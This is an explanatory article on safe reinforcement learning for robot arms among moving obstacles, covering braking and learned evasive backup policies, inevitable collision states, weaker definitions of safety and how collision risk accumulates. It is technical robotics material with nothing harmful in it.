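# Safe reinforcement learning where no state is permanently safe

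## Why does a learning robot need a safe state to fall back on?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that learn by trial and error but must not do damage, either during learning or afterwards. For example, a robot arm that tries out a bad movement can hit the table under it, another part of itself or a person nearby. Engineers usually guard against this by making sure that the robot can retreat at any moment to a state in which nothing bad can happen. For an arm bolted to a table, that state is a standstill. Stopping works very well when the objects around the arm are stationary, but a flying ball or a person's hand can still strike an arm that has stopped.

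### Learning by trial and error

Sutton and Barto, in the standard introductory textbook, define reinforcement learning as learning which action to take in each situation to maximise a numerical reward. The learner isn't told which action is right and has to find out by trying. The reward may also come late, because an action affects the next situation and, through it, everything that follows.

Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, applies the field's usual formalism, the Markov decision process, to a moving robot. It has five parts:

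- the states $s$, each a description of the system so complete that its earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next;
- the actions $a$, one of which the robot takes at each time step $t$;
- the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- the reward function $R(s, a)$, a single number for how well the action serves the goal;
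- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}).$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. In a typical reaching task, the reward at each step is how much closer the hand moved to a target point. The policy that learns such a task is called the task policy.

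Kiemel uses model-free reinforcement learning, in which the transition probabilities remain unknown and the algorithm learns only from the actions it has tried and the rewards that followed. Nobody has to write equations for the robot's surroundings, but the policy cannot learn from a collision penalty until collisions have happened.

Collisions happen early in training. The task policy is usually a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve for each joint, and the computer draws the action from these curves. The network's parameters start out random, so the first movements are close to random too. The randomness shrinks as the robot learns, but even a trained policy can choose badly in some states because training maximises average performance. Many groups therefore train in a physics simulator, where a crash does no physical damage. However, the simulator never matches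 the real world exactly, so transferring the policy to a real arm can cause new collisions.

### An arm that cannot stop at once

Most of the experiments use the KUKA iiwa, an industrial arm with seven rotating joints and a fixed base. The policy chooses a new action every 0.1 s. The state contains the position, velocity and acceleration of each joint (21 numbers), plus the information the policy needs about obstacles and the task. An action consists of one number $m$ between −1 and 1 for each joint.

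Every joint has limits. With $\theta$ for the joint's angle and dots for rates of change, they are

$$p_{\min}\le\theta\le p_{\max},\quad v_{\min}\le\dot\theta\le v_{\max},\quad a_{\min}\le\ddot\theta\le a_{\max},\quad j_{\min}\le\dddot\theta\le j_{\max}.$$

The last quantity is the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes. Limiting it reduces vibration and wear. Together, the four limits prevent the arm from stopping or dodging instantly. A fast-moving joint has to reverse its acceleration, within the jerk limit, before its speed falls, and it keeps turning in the meantime.

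An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020), builds these limits into the meaning of an action. Before each step the computer works out the lowest and the highest acceleration, $\ddot\theta_{\text{lo}}$ and $\ddot\theta_{\text{hi}}$, from which the joint can still continue within all four limits for ever. The action then picks a point between them:

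$$\ddot\theta_{t+1}=\ddot\theta_{\text{lo}}+\frac{1+m}{2}\,(\ddot\theta_{\text{hi}}-\ddot\theta_{\text{lo}}).$$

An action value of 0.5 selects an acceleration three quarters of the way up the range. If the joint is moving fast towards the end of its travel, the range shrinks to accelerations that slow it down, so even a random action brakes the joint.

Kiemel compared this mapping with the more common practice of deducting reward for violations. The robot had to move all its joints as fast as possible, making 240 decisions per second, and Kiemel tested each method on 1,000 five-second trajectories. Under a hard penalty, which cut the reward to zero at any violation, 52.7% of the trajectories still broke a position or velocity limit. A softer penalty that began well before the limit reduced this to 8.0%, but the joints then averaged only 51% of their top speed. With the mapping, no trajectory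 broke a limit and the joints averaged 91% of their top speed, close to the theoretical maximum of 92%.

The mapping can treat each joint separately, but collisions can't be handled one joint at a time, because whether a hand hits the table depends on all seven joints together.

### Braking as a way out

Checking only the next 0.1 s is not enough to prevent a collision, because a robot arm may touch nothing during that step yet end it moving so fast, and so near the table, that no permitted motion can stop it in time. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) starts from the known requirement that the check must cover either an unlimited future or the time until the robot reaches a safe goal state, which is a state from which a safe continuation is known. For an arm on a firm base among stationary objects,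 a standstill qualifies because the arm can stay still without hitting anything.

Their procedure runs as follows at every step.

1. The task policy proposes an action for the next 0.1 s.
2. A physics simulator plays the resulting movement through in advance and adds the fastest permitted braking manoeuvre, until all joints are at rest. This is the background simulation.
3. If the simulation shows no collision, the robot carries out the action. The computer keeps the braking path.
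4. If the simulation shows a collision, the robot drops the action and follows the first piece of the braking path that passed the check one step earlier.

The argument for safety is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which is safe. Each action it carries out ends at the start of a braking path that the simulator has already found free of collisions. If the task policy's next proposed action fails the simulator's check, the robot follows the first 0.1 s of that path, the rest of which is still free of collisions. So the robot has a way to stop at every step, and it returns to the task policy as soon as a proposed action passes the check.

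Braking is thus the simplest form of a backup policy, a separate rule that takes over to avoid a collision and ignores the task. Replacing an action in this way is called an intervention. Kiemel names three conditions for the argument to hold. The simulation has to match reality, apart from small errors that a safety distance can absorb. Its horizon, the number of future steps it covers, has to be long enough, and here it runs until the robot stops. The robot also has to start in a safe state.

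The dissertation tests the method in simulation with one, two and three KUKA arms and with ARMAR-6, a humanoid robot on a stable base with 17 controlled joints. The robots had to touch randomly placed target points. The tests covered eight combinations of robot and task, each with two hours of motion (900 episodes of eight seconds). No collision occurred, whether the actions were random or came from a trained policy. The safety distance was 1 cm, but one trained ARMAR-6 policy came within 0.21 cm of a collision. The background simulation checked planned positions 100 times a second, whereas the evaluation measured actual positions 240 times a second, so the safety distance had to cover movement between checks and deviations from the planned positions.

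Another experiment with ARMAR-6, which had one target for each hand, separates the effect of training from the effect of the braking check. The action adjustment rate is the share of the task policy's actions that the backup policy replaced.

| ARMAR-6 policy | Targets per second | Episodes with a collision | Action adjustment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no check | 0.01 | 75.0% | – |
| Trained and tested without the check | 2.32 | 64.8% | – |
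| Trained without the check, tested with it | 1.86 | 0.0% | 23.0% |
| Trained and tested with the check | 2.01 | 0.0% | 9.1% |

Training alone made the robot about two hundred times better at its task but hardly any safer, because the reward counted only progress towards the targets. The check removed the collisions but reduced performance. The loss was smaller when the check was already active during training, because the policy could then learn to avoid movements that led to an intervention. Basing the reward on planned instead of actual positions reduced the loss further, to 2.20 targets per second.

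The check also protects against changes that the task policy was not trained to handle. After training, Kiemel turned a monitor in front of a real KUKA arm so that it blocked the way to a target. The arm still set off towards the target, but it braked when the background simulation, which included the monitor's new position, showed a collision. The whole process ran in real time, and for one arm the computation, including collision checks, took at most 12% of the duration of the movement.

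### What a standstill takes for granted

Stopping is still the usual fallback in recent work. *X-Safe* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for robot arms among nearly stationary objects, notes that fallback policies are usually stopping controllers and that these tend to reduce performance. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) orders its emergency responses, with a certified braking manoeuvre first, ahead of backing up, replanning and calling a human operator.

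A standstill is a safe state to fall back on only if the robot cannot fall over and nothing else can run into it. Legged robots fail the first condition, because freezing one in mid-stride may make it fall (*Physical AI*, 2026). *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore uses a separate controller for stopping. This controller succeeds only from some states, so the paper trains a neural network to recognise them.

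The second condition concerns the robot's surroundings, and no controller for the robot can bring it about. Kiemel and Kröger acknowledged that no method can guarantee collision avoidance among arbitrarily moving obstacles. They limited their own method to stationary obstacles and robots under common control, and suggested virtual walls to keep the arm out of areas where other things move. That is sound advice for a fenced factory cell, but it does not help if the robot has to work where the balls or the people are.

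### Three environments in which things move

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot arm in settings where no state is permanently safe. It uses three simulated environments built around an arm mounted on a table.

In Space, models of a space station and an asteroid circle the arm on fixed orbits with constant periods. The computer can work out where both will be at any later time, so this environment is deterministic.

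In the Ball environment, balls fly towards the arm one at a time, each along a parabola from a random starting point. The next ball comes after the previous one has missed. For each throw, the simulator picks a random posture of the arm and chooses the release angle so that the ball would hit an arm in that posture. This makes the environment hard, because a ball can reach the arm in any posture. Kiemel designed it this way so that the arm could not stay safe by standing still. The policy receives the position and velocity of the ball in the air but no information about the next throw.

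In Human, a human figure sits or stands beside the table and moves only its arms. A neural network trained to reach for random points controls the figure, which does not react to the robot. The robot's policy receives the current motion of the figure's joints, but not the point the hand is moving toward.

When the robot acted at random with no safety check, a collision occurred after an average of 2.6 s in Space, 3.3 s in Ball and 3.4 s in Human. Kiemel and colleagues then added the braking method as the only fallback.

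| | Space | Ball | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random actions, no check** | | | |
| Mean time until collision | 2.6 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Self-collisions | 30% | 38% | 38% |
| Collisions with the table | 30% | 45% | 41% |
| Collisions with moving objects | 40% | 17% | 21% |
| **Braking as the only fallback** | | | |
| Mean time until collision | 13.9 s | 21.3 s | 31.9 s |
| Collisions with moving objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
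| Action adjustment rate | 9.7% | 8.2% | 7.1% |

Braking eliminated self-collisions and collisions with the table, as the induction argument implies, and every remaining collision was with a moving object. But the mean time until collision was only 13.9 s in Space, 21.3 s in Ball and 31.9 s in Human, which is far too short for a robot that has to work for hours.

Even these figures overstate how well braking protects against moving objects. In the runs without a check, 40% of the collisions in Space involved a moving object, or about one every 6.5 s of operation. The same calculation gives about one every 19 s in Ball and 16 s in Human. Braking therefore roughly doubled the time between collisions with moving objects in Space and Human, but barely increased it in Ball. The comparison is rough because the unchecked runs lasted only about three seconds each and their starting conditions strongly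 affected the results.

The induction fails at its last step, which assumes that an arm at rest stays safe. The arm takes 2.9 steps on average to stop, a little under 0.3 s, and the background simulation ends there. In the Space environment, the arm may have stopped on the asteroid's orbit, and in Human, between the figure's hand and its target. A longer simulation would show the approaching object sooner, but the arm could still only respond by stopping. An arm in the path of a ball has to move out of the way, so Kiemel and colleagues replaced braking with a backup policy that learns to evade.

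## What can "safe" mean when every state can become dangerous?

If standing still offers no protection, "safe" needs a definition that does not depend on stopping. Robotics has had a strict one since 2004, but it requires knowing how every object around the robot will move. When that is unknown, researchers have used weaker definitions, which differ widely in what counts as a failure.

### A collision-free future without end

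In the most general case, according to Kiemel and colleagues, a robot can safely carry out an action if it knows a movement that can follow the action and continue forever without a collision. A state is permanently safe if the robot can avoid every future collision from it. An arm at rest among stationary objects is in such a state, so a collision-free braking path of 0.3 s was enough to show that an action was safe for unlimited time.

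The opposite is an inevitable collision state, in which the robot will hit something whatever it does. Fraichard and Asama introduced the term in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). Let $\Phi$ be the set of all endless sequences of control commands that the robot can carry out, and let $\phi(s,t)$ be the state that the sequence $\phi$ leads to at time $t$ from the state $s$. Then

$$s \text{ is an inevitable collision state} \iff \forall \phi\in\Phi\ \ \exists t:\ \phi(s,t)\text{ is a collision.}$$

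A collision can be inevitable before the robot touches anything. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h toward a wall 2 m away. It covers that distance in 0.07 s, so neither braking nor steering can prevent the collision.

A state outside this set has at least one way out, but the robot still has to find it. For example, an arm in the path of a ball may well be able to swing aside, but it will still be hit if its only fallback is to brake.

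Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, set out three criteria for a robot that is to stay out of inevitable collision states:

1. It must take its own dynamics into account.
2. It must take into account how the objects around it will move.
3. It must look ahead without limit or as far as a safe goal state, the requirement behind the braking check.

He illustrated them with a robot on a straight track. At speed $v$ and with a maximum deceleration $a$, the robot needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop in front of a stationary object. If the object comes towards it at speed $v_b$, stopping is no longer enough. The robot has to brake, reverse and reach the object's own speed, for which it needs

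$$d=\frac{(v+v_b)^2}{2a}.$$

With both speeds at 1 m/s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the distance needed to avoid a collision rises from 0.25 m to 1 m. If the object is 0.9 m away, a collision is inevitable, but the robot can delay it for 0.68 s by braking and reversing as hard as it can. A robot that checks only the next 0.5 s will therefore find a movement without a collision and wrongly treat its state as safe. Checking 1 s ahead would detect this collision but not all others, because an inevitable collision can be arbitrarily far in the future.

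The escape in this example also requires an endless track, because the robot has to keep reversing. An arm on a fixed base can't retreat forever, so it has to move sideways out of the way.

Fraichard then applied his criteria to robots that had worked among people for long periods. The software of several museum guides treated every visitor as a stationary object. An automated wheelchair, tested in the concourse of Ulm's railway station, used the speeds of the people around it but ignored collisions beyond a fixed horizon. All of these robots violated at least one criterion, yet none had noticeable trouble with collisions. Fraichard suggested that the people had avoided the robots, and that there could have been collisions if the people had been blind. He called this a conjecture and did not test it. If he was right, a good record among attentive people is weak evidence that the robot itself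 is safe. The simulated figure in the Human environment does not react to the arm, so it is a stricter test in this respect than museum visitors are.

### When nobody knows what comes next

The criteria assume a complete model of the robot's surroundings, including their future. Without one, guaranteeing safety means allowing for everything that could happen. *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2011) applies this to an object whose top speed is known but whose future movement is not. The object could be anywhere within a disc whose radius grows at that top speed. For a hand that can move at 2 m/s, the radius is 1 m after half a second and 10 m after five seconds, by which time the disc covers most rooms. From then on, a collision is possible at every position in the room, so no endless movement is certain to be collision-free and every state fails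 the strict test.

When every state can become dangerous, this definition is useless because it no longer separates good states from bad ones. A robot arm resting a metre from someone's hand and one about to strike it both count as unsafe. Bouraine and colleagues concluded that it is better to guarantee something than nothing, and accepted a weaker guarantee.

Permanent safety is possible in some cases. One cited result guarantees collision-free motion for robots that move on a plane if the robot's top speed is a certain multiple of the objects' top speed. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* achieves unlimited safety in two special cases but states that this isn't possible in general. Unlike a fast mobile robot, a table-mounted arm can't outrun the objects around it, however fast its joints are, because its base is fixed.

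### Weaker guarantees

Two incidents help compare the weaker definitions of safety. In both, a robot arm has stopped moving. In the first, a thrown ball hits it, and in the second, a person who is looking elsewhere walks into it.

| Definition | Guarantee | Ball hits the resting arm | Person walks into the resting arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | No collision during the next $T$ seconds | A failure only if it happens within $T$ | A failure only if it happens within $T$ |
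| Passive safety | The robot has stopped before any contact | No failure | No failure |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot has stopped, and the other party had room to avoid it | Unattainable, since a ball cannot brake | A failure if the arm stopped too close for the person to react |
| Responsibility-based safety | The robot never causes the collision | No failure; the thrower caused it | No failure, unless the rules oblige the arm to keep clear |
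| Bounded collision probability | A collision within a stated period has at most probability $\varepsilon$ | A collision, but one is no proof of failure | A collision, but one is no proof of failure |
| Long mean time until collision | Collisions are rare on average | Lowers the average | Lowers the average |

**Finite horizon.** Planners often must use a finite horizon because a robot among moving objects has only limited time to decide. Petti and Fraichard note in *Partial Motion Planning Framework for Reactive Planning within Dynamic Environments* that in many real situations this time is too short to compute a complete motion to the goal. The hope is that the robot will find a new safe movement before the current one ends. In Kiemel's version, a check covers one step of the task policy and $N$ steps of the backup policy. The guarantee lapses unless another check succeeds within $N+1$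 steps, which is 2.1 s for $N=20$. Even while the guarantee holds, the robot may be heading for a state it cannot safely leave, as in the track example.

A finite horizon can be enough if the objects move predictably. For each obstacle, *The Nonlinear Velocity Obstacle Revisited* calculates the shortest horizon that still keeps the robot clear of inevitable collision states. In the Ball environment, this could work for the ball in the air but not for the next one, whose direction isn't known yet.

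A state is **passively safe** if at least one braking manoeuvre from it brings the robot to a stop without a collision. Collisions after the robot has stopped don't count. In the formal treatment by Bouraine and colleagues, a robot at rest is always passively safe, even while something is hitting it. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) credits the idea to *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009).

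Braking gives essentially this guarantee in the three environments of Kiemel and colleagues. In Space, a simulation can reproduce the orbits exactly, so an arm that checks every braking path against them would be hit only after it had stopped. The mean of 13.9 s until a collision is thus compatible with perfect passive safety. An arm that needs 0.3 s to stop has to start braking while a ball flying at 5 m/s is still at least 1.5 m away. If it does, the ball hits a stationary arm, which, oddly, still satisfies the definition.

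Passive safety is more useful around people, because a stopped arm adds no speed of its own to the impact. Bouraine and colleagues also point out that there would be no collisions if every moving object followed the same rule. People might come close to following it, unlike balls.

Even this modest guarantee depends on an assumption about how fast obstacles can move. The robot that Aniculaesei and colleagues modelled brakes when an obstacle comes closer than the sum of the robot's braking distance, the distance the obstacle covers at its assumed top speed while the robot brakes, and a buffer. If the obstacle's real top speed is 0.25 instead of the assumed 0.2, the robot can brake too late and still be moving on contact. Aniculaesei and colleagues therefore added a monitor that compares the assumption with what the robot observes.

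**Passive friendly safety.** A passively safe robot can stop right in front of someone who has no chance of avoiding it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, call this going "kamikaze" and use a theorem prover to verify controllers that do not do it. The friendly robot leaves the other party enough room to stop as well. To do so it needs two more facts, the longest time that the other party takes to react and the weakest braking to expect. For a person who walks at 1.4 m/s, reacts after half a second and slows down at 2 m/s², the required distance is

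$$1.4\times0.5+\frac{1.4^2}{2\times2}\approx1.2\ \text{m}.$$

The arm would have to stop at least that far ahead of the person. Someone looking at a phone may take two seconds to react, and then the calculation no longer holds. The required distance for a ball is infinite because it cannot brake.

**Responsibility-based safety.** Mitsch and colleagues' general aim is a robot that is never to blame for a collision. In one variant, the robot is responsible for obstacles in front of it and beside it, but not for one that hits it from behind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed the idea for road traffic in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For instance, their rules require a car to keep enough distance to stop in time if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. A car that follows the rules can still be hit, but it will not have caused the accident.

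Such a definition depends on good rules for assigning blame. Roads have rules about who must give way, but a workbench shared by two people and a robot arm usually has none, so someone would have to write them. In the Ball environment, the thrower aims at the arm and is always to blame, so even an arm that never moved would count as perfectly safe.

**Bounded probability.** A statistical definition limits the probability of any impact, whoever caused it. Kiemel distinguishes three levels of strictness. Hard constraints always hold, probabilistic constraints hold with a stated probability, and soft constraints only encourage the robot to comply. He claims the hard level for joint limits and for braking among stationary objects, but only the soft level for moving obstacles. A stated probability would require a reliable model of how the obstacles move. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff likewise note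 that predictions of human motion often work well but give no strict guarantee when a person does something unexpected.

A bound on probability also means little without the period it covers. A limit of 1% for every eight seconds is much looser than a limit of 1% for an eight-hour shift, because the shift contains 3,600 eight-second periods.

**Mean time until collision** is the weakest of the six definitions of safety because it guarantees nothing about any particular minute. Anyone can measure it by letting the robot run, but it is easy to misread.

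### What a small risk adds up to

Let $h_t$ be the probability that a collision happens at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The probability that the robot gets through $n$ steps without a collision is

$$S_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t).$$

If the risk never falls below some value $h>0$, then

$$S_n\le(1-h)^n,$$

and the right-hand side tends to zero as $n$ grows. However small $h$ is, a collision is then certain to happen sooner or later, and the mean time until it happens is at most $1/h$ steps. No state is permanently safe under this condition.

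A collision is certain to happen eventually if the risk at each step never falls below some fixed level above zero, but it may never happen if the risk keeps shrinking. For example, if the risk is 1% at the first step and halves at each step after that, the risks add up to 2%, so the robot has at least a 98% chance of never colliding. A robot that withdraws to a place nothing else can reach is in this position.

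In the Ball environment, Kiemel and colleagues let the backup policy do nothing but evade and measured a mean time until collision of 85.4 s. To turn this into a probability of survival, assume a constant hazard rate, that is, a constant probability of a collision per unit of time as long as none has happened. The probability of getting through $t$ seconds is then

$$S(t)=e^{-t/85.4}.$$

The risk in a single step of 0.1 s is about 0.12%, which is small, but it accumulates. The arm has a 91% chance of getting through an eight-second episode unharmed, about a 50% chance of getting through a minute, and about a $5\times10^{-19}$ chance of getting through an hour. Only 37% of the runs last as long as the mean run length.

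The constant rate is a simplification, because the danger rises as a ball approaches and falls once it has passed. The formula is therefore rough over a few seconds and more accurate over many throws. The 85.4 s figure is also somewhat optimistic, because Kiemel and colleagues chose starting states from which no collision occurred in the first two seconds. Neither point changes the conclusion for a one-hour period.

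If a useful robot must have a 99% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a collision, the same formula gives a required mean time until collision of about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days of uninterrupted operation. That is more than 30,000 times the figure for Ball.

### No refuge, or a refuge that stops the work

In the 2024 paper by Kiemel and colleagues, the backup policy can steer the arm into a region where no collisions with moving objects occur in the Human and Space environments, but Ball has no such region. Their measurements fit this description, with a mean time until collision of more than 40,000 s in Human and in Space, against 85.4 s in Ball. The abstract, however, mentions the human-robot scenario and the ball environment together and adds that no state can be considered permanently safe, which can be read as a statement about both.

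Human has permanently safe states because the simulated person moves only the arms and stays beside the table, so the robot can withdraw beyond the person's reach. The danger comes from doing the task. The operator can therefore make the robot as safe as they like by accepting that it will get less done. How much less depends on the task. A robot that has to touch points within the person's reach must keep returning to danger, whereas one that throws balls at a target may be able to do so from a distance.

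The arm's refuge also depends on how the simulation is set up. A real person can stand up and walk round the table, and the growing disc would then soon cover the refuge too. A barrier or a fixed seat would restore the refuge, but only by limiting where the person can go.

In Ball, giving up the task removes the risk that the task adds, but the arm can still fail to dodge. Only a better evasive movement can reduce this remaining risk, so the quality of the backup policy matters much more in Ball than in Human.

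The lack of a refuge does not prove that no state is permanently safe, because an arm quick enough to dodge every possible throw would be permanently safe even among the balls. A ball's path is predictable once it is in the air, so dodging it depends on whether the flight lasts long enough for the arm to move out of the way within its joint limits. Given how the simulator aims the balls, there are probably some throws that no policy could dodge. But the 85.4 s figure comes from one trained policy, and the paper gives no upper limit for what a better one could achieve.

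### The price of certainty

A robot that has a refuge can also be too careful. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described what became known as the freezing robot problem, which arises when a robot has to cross a crowd. The robot predicts where each person might go and looks for a path that avoids all of these places. In a dense crowd the predictions cover every path forward, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours where a person would walk through.

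Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts for each individual would not get a robot through a dense crowd, because there may be no gap until somebody makes one. People get through because they make room for each other. A robot that assumes they will hold their course whatever it does cannot foresee the gaps they would make for it. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the people and the robot jointly, so that the robot could count on some cooperation.

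That cooperation makes people walk further to get round the robot. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) treat this extra distance as a disturbance to be kept small in *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics*. They also warn that methods which rely on precise predictions of pedestrians can fail when someone behaves unexpectedly. This approach turns Fraichard's conjecture about the museum guides into a design principle. The robot moves freely because it relies on people to do part of the avoiding, so it is at risk from anyone who does not see it.

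For a robot arm beside a table, the equivalent of freezing is staying in the refuge while a person is near. This is safe but achieves nothing, so an arm that shares the table with people has to accept some risk of contact.

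## How can a learned evasive policy replace the missing safe state?

Braking is an easy backup policy to specify because it always ends in a standstill. Evading is harder to specify because the right movement depends on where the ball is, how fast it is flying and how the arm is moving. Kiemel and colleagues therefore train a backup policy to evade by trial and error before training any task policy. They then use the backup policy to identify the task policy's dangerous actions and replace them.

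### Training the arm to dodge

The backup policy is a neural network with two hidden layers. Its inputs are the position, velocity and acceleration of each joint and the current state of the moving objects. It receives no information about the task, such as the position of a target point. Its outputs pass through the same action mapping as the task policy's, so the arm stays within its joint limits whichever policy is in control.

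The reward at each step has four parts:

$$r_t=w_1R_{\text{moving}}+w_2R_{\text{static}}+w_3R_{\text{self}}+R_{\text{end}}.$$

The first three parts of the reward depend on the arm's smallest distance to a moving object, to a stationary object and to a collision with itself. Each rises with distance up to a threshold, which encourages the policy to keep the arm clear but not to move it as far away as possible. The weights $w_1$ to $w_3$ set their relative importance. The last part is a bonus for reaching the end of the episode without a collision. None of the parts is ever negative. Because a collision ends the episode, a policy that received a negative reward at each step could reduce its total penalty by crashing early.

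An episode lasts 2 s (20 steps of 0.1 s) and starts in the middle of a random movement, because the backup policy may later have to take over while the arm is swinging towards a target. The simulator places the moving objects at random and draws joint positions until it finds a collision-free posture. It then adds a random velocity and acceleration for each joint. If a combination leaves no permitted way to continue, for instance because a joint is turning fast just before the end of its travel, the simulator draws a new one.

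Kiemel and colleagues freeze the backup policy after training. It cannot learn from later mistakes, so its training has to cover a wide range of situations. But the same network can then protect the arm during any task in that environment. Kiemel and colleagues contrast this with a method by Thananjeyan and colleagues, in which the backup policy depends on the current task policy.

| | Space | Ball | Human |
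|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-free episodes before training | 38% | 48% | 51% |
| Collision-free episodes after training | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| Mean time until collision, from checked starts | >40,000 s | 85.4 s | >40,000 s |

The success rate cannot reach 100%, because some random starts leave the arm no way to escape. The last row leaves out most of these cases, since it covers only starts from which the trained policy avoided a collision for the first 2 s. A rough comparison of the rows suggests that most failures in training come from difficult starts. At one collision every 85.4 s, about 2% of two-second episodes in Ball would end in a collision, but 9% did. In Space, the expected share is almost zero, but the actual share was also 9%. It is unknown how many of the difficult starts a better policy could have survived.

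### Checking an action against its consequences

The background simulation works as it does with braking, except that after simulating the proposed action, it runs the evasive backup policy for $N$ steps.

Suppose the action proposed at step $t$ passes this check, but the one proposed at step $t+1$ would let a ball hit the arm. The computer then uses the backup policy's action, which the simulation at step $t$ already included. This works only if the backup policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so Kiemel requires it to be deterministic. The task policy can still sample its actions at random.

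A proposed action passes if the evasive backup policy could still keep the arm from colliding afterwards. The better the backup policy is at evading, the more freedom the task policy has. With random actions and $N=20$, the evasive policy replaced 7.5% of the actions in Space, 7.1% in Ball and 4.5% in Human. Braking replaced more actions in all three environments and still led to earlier collisions.

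### Where the guarantee ends

Kiemel and colleagues state that the arm never collides if the simulation matches reality and the computer finds a collision-free backup trajectory at least once every $N+1$ steps.

Braking among stationary objects meets the second condition automatically, but an evasive movement may end with the arm still moving and another ball approaching. For example, with $N=2$, a successful check at step $t$ covers the proposed action and two backup actions. If the proposals at $t+1$ and $t+2$ both fail, the arm uses both backup actions. If the proposal at $t+3$ also fails, the backup policy continues, but the outcome of its next action has not been checked.

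*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) had already described a similar check, called model predictive shielding. A shield checks each action against a safety condition and blocks or replaces those that fail. As Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in their review *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, the simulated movement must avoid collisions and also end in a set of states $S_0$ that the backup policy never has to leave:

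$$s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+N+1}\ \text{are collision-free}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{t+N+1}\in S_0.$$

The second requirement extends the guarantee from a limited time to an unlimited one. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), for example, the robot must be able to reach an equilibrium point, such as a standstill after braking. Kiemel and colleagues check only the first requirement. In Ball, $S_0$ would have to consist of states from which the backup policy can dodge every future throw, and no such set is known.

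Kiemel describes how to restore the strict guarantee in environments where the obstacles move predictably and there is an area they never enter. The computer would add a braking manoeuvre to the end of the evasive movement and accept an action only if the arm came to rest in that area. Space appears to meet both requirements, since its obstacles follow fixed orbits that leave such an area free. Human meets only the second requirement, and Ball meets neither.

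Without such an extension, the method can fail in three ways:

- **The start is unsafe.** A ball may already be so close that even the backup policy's movement ends in a collision. No earlier check exists that could have prevented this.
- **The horizon is too short.** The check may end just before the ball arrives. By the time a later check includes the collision, the arm may be moving too fast in the wrong direction to get away.
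- **The surroundings are unpredictable.** In Ball, the simulator has to invent the next throw. The arm may pass the check against a ball from the left, and then the real one comes from the right.

### How far ahead the check must look

Kiemel and colleagues tested five horizons with random actions in place of a task policy, which is roughly how an untrained robot behaves. Every run began in a state from which the backup policy could avoid a collision for 3 s, so unsafe starts could not cause failures. For Ball and Human, they also tested a deterministic version in which the background simulation predicted future movements correctly. This removed the third cause of failure, leaving the horizon as the only possible cause.

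Mean time until collision:

| Horizon | Space | Ball, unpredictable | Ball, deterministic | Human, unpredictable | Human, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N=0$ | 2.7 s | 3.6 s | 3.8 s | 3.7 s | 3.7 s |
| $N=1$ | 6.8 s | 10.4 s | 10.9 s | 11.1 s | 11.3 s |
| $N=5$ | 170.4 s | 64.1 s | 68.7 s | 62.9 s | 700.6 s |
| $N=20$ | >2,000 s | 160.3 s | 164.7 s | 72.3 s | >2,000 s |
| $N=30$ | >2,000 s | 116.3 s | 181.6 s | 64.5 s | >2,000 s |

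With $N=0$, the simulation covers only the proposed action, and the arm lasts hardly longer than with no check, because a collision 0.1 s away is usually too close to avoid. One backup step helps a little, but $N$ must be at least 5 for the arm to do clearly better than it does with braking.

In the deterministic environments, a longer horizon reveals collisions while there is still time to evade them. With a horizon of $N=0$, most collisions were with the table or the arm itself. From $N=5$ onwards, all remaining collisions in the deterministic environments were with moving objects.

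In the unpredictable versions at $N=20$, 4% of the collisions in Ball and 13% in Human were with the table or the arm itself. This is about one every 67 minutes in Ball and one every 9 minutes in Human, whereas braking had prevented them completely. Kiemel attributes them to the difference between the simulated and the actual future. A plausible explanation is that the evasive movement depends on the ball or the hand. If the real ball takes a different path from the simulated one, the backup policy also moves the arm differently, and that movement has not been checked for collisions with the table. A braking path depends only on the arm's joints, so a wrong prediction about the ball does not change it.

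The same mismatch limits the benefit of a long horizon. In Ball, a simulation begins with the ball in the air, whose path is known, and continues with an invented ball once the first has passed. The check may then reject a harmless action because the invented ball hits the arm, or accept a dangerous one because it misses. A longer horizon spends more of the simulation on invented events. From $N=20$ to $N=30$, the mean time until collision fell from 160.3 s to 116.3 s when the next throw was unknown, but rose from 164.7 s to 181.6 s when it was known.

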